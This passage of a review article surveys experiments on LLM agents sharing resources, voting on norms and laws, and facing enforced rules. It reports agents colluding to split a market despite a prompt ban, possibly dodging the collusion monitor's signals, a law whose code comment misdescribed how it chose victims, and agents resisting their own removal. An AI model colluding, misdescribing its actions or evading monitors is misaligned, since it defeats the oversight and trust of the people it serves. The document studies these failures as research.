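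For the warnings to maintain a norm, they would also have to change what agents do. Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents followed the instructions, or whether agents posted fewer instructions after being warned. Agents' replies to the warnings would not show whether their behaviour changed, because a language model can easily apologise and promise to change without doing so. Anagnou and Salge suggest using the logs of deployed agents to recreate a situation and run it again without the other agents' reactions. If agents on Moltbook kept posting the same instructions whether or not anyone objected, the warnings would be a shared habit rather than enforcement of a norm.

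## Will language-model agents adopt and write rules that bind them?

When agents on Moltbook ignore a warning, the others can do little except repeat it. In other experiments, language-model agents can choose the rules they live under, elect a leader, or write laws that a computer enforces.

Many of these experiments build on GovSim, a simulated fishery from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024). Agents share a lake, decide how much to catch and then talk about it. The remaining fish reproduce, but most groups left too few behind. Groups did better when the prompt stated that the lake would be empty if everyone caught more than a certain amount. This suggests agents often hadn't worked out how their combined catch would affect the lake.

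In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. Some ordinary models kept contributions high, but models that reason at length before answering often free-rode. This may be because longer reasoning makes the selfish move easier to find. In the five-player game, a quick answer might be that everyone should contribute, but a careful calculation shows that each player earns more by not contributing.

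### Voting on a norm

In both experiments, agents knew how their actions affected their payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld this information, so agents sharing a resource had to learn from experience. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing, and consumed a fixed amount.
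2. It could pay to punish another agent.
3. It saw how well some of the others were doing, and could imitate the successful ones.
4. It proposed a norm in plain language, and the group voted for one proposal, which every agent saw in the next round.

Agents started with either altruistic beliefs, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or selfish ones, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Some groups mixed the two. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

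Where fish reproduced slowly, groups of larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. But where fish reproduced quickly, some altruistic groups caught too little and starved.

DeepSeek-R1 did best in these richer waters. Its groups often reached the 50-round limit, especially when they started out selfish. They kept adjusting their norm, and late in the game they cautiously raised the amount of fishing it allowed. GPT-4o groups hardly changed theirs and typically lasted about 30 rounds. A group therefore needed to notice when its norm was too strict, in addition to having good intentions.

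Gupta and colleagues then removed imitation, the vote or both with three of the models. The figure for groups with both imitation and the vote is derived from the overall average of 21.0 rounds.

| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither imitate nor vote | 16.2 |
| Imitate only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

Groups that could only vote lasted longest, and those that started out selfish averaged 38 rounds. Imitation may have hurt because the agents that do best in the short run often overfish. Willis and colleagues found a similar problem when simulated users copied whoever earned more. In their shared-resource game, groups of four got 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best, but groups of 64 got only 15 per cent.

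Voting did not help every model. GPT-4o groups that could only vote averaged 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models. It is also unclear how much punishment contributed. Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation collapsed faster without punishment, but in simpler agents that followed fixed formulas.

A group can also vote for a leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared groups that elected a leader with groups that had an appointed leader or none. Groups with elections had the best welfare and survival, and they most often elected agents whose goal was to maximise the whole group's reward. Elections may therefore have helped by putting such agents in charge, whether or not agents were more willing to follow a leader they had chosen. The leader could set the agenda and guide the discussion,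 but each agent still decided how much to catch.

### Stated rules and enforced rules

A rule in a prompt, like a leader's advice, works only if agents choose to follow it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a rule that agents only read with one that a program enforced.

Two agents ran firms that sold the same two products, and each decided how much of each product to make. They could earn more by dividing the market, so that each firm made mostly one product and faced little competition. This is a form of collusion. The researchers tested three versions of the market:

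- **No rule.** The firms simply tried to make money.
- **Stated rule.** The prompt banned collusion, but there were no penalties.
- **Enforced rule.** A program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output and market shares. It issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm. Firms that stopped colluding could return to good standing.

They ran each version 90 times, using three models in matching and mixed pairs, and scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

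| | No rule | Stated rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast agents | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The stated rule made little difference overall. It seemed to improve results with Grok-4 Fast and worsen them with GPT-5 Mini, but each of those findings comes from only 15 runs.

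Enforcement should deter a violation if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the gain. In the five-player game, a player gains 6 units by free-riding, so a fine of 12 would be enough if at least half of free-riders received it. The players would not have to care about the rule. In a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) see this as the main attraction of the approach. They argue that because developers can't be sure training has given a model the goals they intended, developers should also design environments in which an agent does best by complying.

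The market experiment is good evidence that a ban in a prompt can be too weak, but it may overstate how well enforcement worked. The program watched for specialised production and lopsided market shares, and the researchers scored collusion by the same two signs. Agents could have learned to avoid those signs while limiting competition in some other way. Profits were lower under the enforced rule, but the 427 fines the program imposed could themselves have lowered profits. Firms also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, which may have reduced collusion even without the fines.

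### Laws that agents write themselves

The researchers wrote the rules for that market, and their program enforced them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) kept the automatic enforcement but had the agents write the rules.

Five agents share a lake, as in GovSim, for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings starves. After each harvest the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. The agents then talk, and each can propose a law written as a short computer program. Laws can limit catches, penalise agents that exceed the limit, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group.

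A checker tests each law on a copy of the game. Voters see a one-sentence summary of the law and a preview of its immediate effects. If a majority approves the law, it runs every round until the group changes or repeals it. Nobody has to give up anything to enforce it, so there is no second-order free-rider problem.

Rehm tested eight models in three versions of the lake, with five runs per model. In two versions the lake's capacity shrank during the first few rounds. A run counted as a success if the group reached the twelfth round without anyone starving. Agents that a law had removed did not count as starved.

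| Final capacity of the lake | Fish it can supply per round | Fish five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weak. If laws made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3.5 per cent of the time. But Rehm ran six such tests, which makes a lucky result more likely, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21 per cent. The effect also varied between models. With laws, successes in five runs rose from none to four for Claude Haiku 4.5 groups but fell from three to one for Mistral Small 4 groups.

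When fish were scarce, laws made no clear difference. In the middle version, a group could keep all five agents alive by saving part of the early surplus, but hardly any groups did. In the harshest version, the lake could not feed all five. Once its capacity is 56, four agents can live on it indefinitely, because they take 28 fish, seven each, and the other 28 double to 56. Five agents take 35, and the remaining 21 double to 42. The next harvest leaves only 7, which double to 14, enough for two agents. Unless the group has savings, it can avoid starvation only by removing someone.

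### Why agents rejected the laws that might have saved them

A law that limits everyone's catch can benefit every voter, much as a binding contract could benefit all five players in the public goods game, but a law that removes a player always leaves that player worse off.

Agents proposed many removal laws but seldom passed them. Across the three lakes, laws whose preview showed a named agent leaving made up 17 per cent of proposals. Only 1.6 per cent of these passed, compared with 35 per cent of catch limits. Nearly all removal laws used a general test, such as an agent's place in a list, so it was the preview that showed whom the law would remove. In the harshest version, agents voted for their own removal laws 66 per cent of the time if the preview showed only others leaving, and 19 per cent if it showed that they would have to leave themselves.

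Self-interest does not fully explain these votes, though. An agent that a law would spare should support it if everyone would otherwise starve. But even those agents voted in favour only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the agents facing removal.

Some voters may have had good reasons to object. Removing one agent early could have been enough, but 91 of the 118 proposed laws that named victims in the harshest version would have removed at least two. The only one of the 91 to pass removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. A comment in its code described a fair lottery, but the code chose agents by how long they had been in the game. The group was the only one in that version under ordinary voting to reach the end without starvation.

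To find out what voters were objecting to, Rehm took a law that one group had passed and changed when it would remove an agent. In some versions the removal happened at once, and in others it happened only if the fish stock later fell to a critical level. Some ballots named the agent that would have to leave, while others did not. These are the shares of votes in favour:

| Removal | Agent named | Agent not named |
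|---|---|---|
| At once | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| In a later crisis | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Agents were much more willing to approve a removal that might happen later, especially if they didn't know which agent would be removed. Naming the voter as the agent to be removed lowered approval of a later removal by 39 percentage points, while naming another agent lowered it by only 5.5 points.

When the removal was deferred and the ballot named nobody, about two-thirds of voters who saw the summary still mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so voters were not simply overlooking it. Showing voters the full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both immediate and deferred removals, but approval of the two still differed widely.

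A group might therefore pass a removal law more easily if the law applies only in a crisis, but by then it may be too late for removing a member to help. Groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded in all seven cases, while groups that waited until the seventh round or later succeeded in one of six. Groups that acted early may also have been in better shape to begin with.

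Wording had an even larger effect. In another test, agents voted on a law to remove one named agent, and some first read an extra note. The table gives the share of votes in favour.

| Additional note | To remove oneself, harshest version | To remove another agent, all versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 50% |
| Agents have a duty to the community | 91% | 56% |
| Agents should put their own survival first | 2.5% | 63% |
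| The removed agent will not survive | 23% | 40% |
| Removal requires proof of a violation and a warning | 14% | 23% |

The note about duty also endorsed removals and promised that the group's survival would reward sacrifice, so an appeal to duty alone might have had less effect. Still, a few sentences could nearly reverse the agents' votes while hardly changing their stated moral views. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots whichever note they read.

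The last note lowered support for removing another agent more than did the news that the agent would die. Agents that voted no may simply have been obeying the note, since nobody had shown that the agent had broken a rule. So a stated rule mattered a good deal here, unlike the ban on collusion, perhaps because following it didn't require agents to give up a profit.

Across all three versions, agents without a note voted to remove themselves 15 per cent of the time and to remove another agent 50 per cent of the time. The prompt did not tell them to protect themselves, so the models may have inherited this self-interest from human writing, though it is not very stable if a short note can override it.

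### Motive, foresight or voting procedure?

A group may fail because its members don't want what the group needs, don't see trouble coming, or have a voting procedure that blocks a solution. Rehm tried three changes to the harshest version that help separate these problems. One let a single agent pass laws without a vote, another had agents reason for longer, and the third gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. Once the lake has shrunk, the five agents together fall 7 fish short each round, so the treasury could in principle cover the shortage for 14 rounds, but the agents had to pass a law to share it out.

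| | No change | One agent decides | Longer reasoning | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 1 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

For Qwen 3.5 122B, majority voting looks like the main obstacle. Its agents proposed 50 removal laws under that rule and passed none, but four of its five groups succeeded when one agent could decide alone.

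GPT-5.4 Mini's agents seem to have lacked foresight. Without longer reasoning, they never proposed a removal law, so abolishing the vote made no difference. With longer reasoning, they proposed five and passed them all.

Qwen 3.5 Flash groups succeeded only when it was possible to keep everyone. The agents may have been unwilling to sacrifice anyone, but this can't fully explain the failures, because groups still failed when a single decision-maker passed removal laws. These findings are tentative because each cell had only five runs.

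Voting was not the main obstacle for most groups, since 34 of 40 failed even when one agent could decide alone and every removal law passed. Timing probably mattered too. In the three arrangements with a vote, all 30 groups that passed no law or passed their first one in the fourth round or later failed.

Longer reasoning helped Rehm's agents, although reasoning models often free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. The difference may be that Rehm's agents could bind one another. A player who reasons carefully has reason to keep its contribution when that is its only choice to make, but to support a law that binds all players when it can also vote for one.

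Foresight is easier to see in an experiment without voting. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model each manage a household that shared an energy reserve with the others. Each household had surplus electricity by day and needed more at night. It could store energy, contribute some to the reserve, cut its use or draw from the reserve. Each agent's only goal was to keep its household supplied for as long as possible. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, but the prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve supplied later.

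The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. Together the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it. Groups of all three models sustained the reserve when it could refill by at least that much. But when it could refill by only 9.2 kilowatt-hours a round, 29 of 30 groups almost emptied it, although they could have avoided this by cutting back or contributing more. More than 90 per cent of the resulting shortfall came in the second half of the game, so the agents mostly harmed their own later supply.

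Even selfish households could have done better than the language models if they were patient enough. The researchers calculated how such households would behave at different discount factors, the measure of patience from the repeated five-player game. The households would preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 but drain it at 0.90, much as the language models did. The agents therefore behaved like impatient players, although nobody had told them to value the present more.

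More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 Mini or Grok 4.3. The calculation also assumes that households settle on an equilibrium, but agents that cannot talk to each other may fail to reach one even if they plan ahead. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, and a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same decline. Researchers could test for poor planning and misunderstanding by asking each agent to predict the reserve's level several rounds ahead, and for a failure to coordinate by letting the same agents vote on a binding limit.
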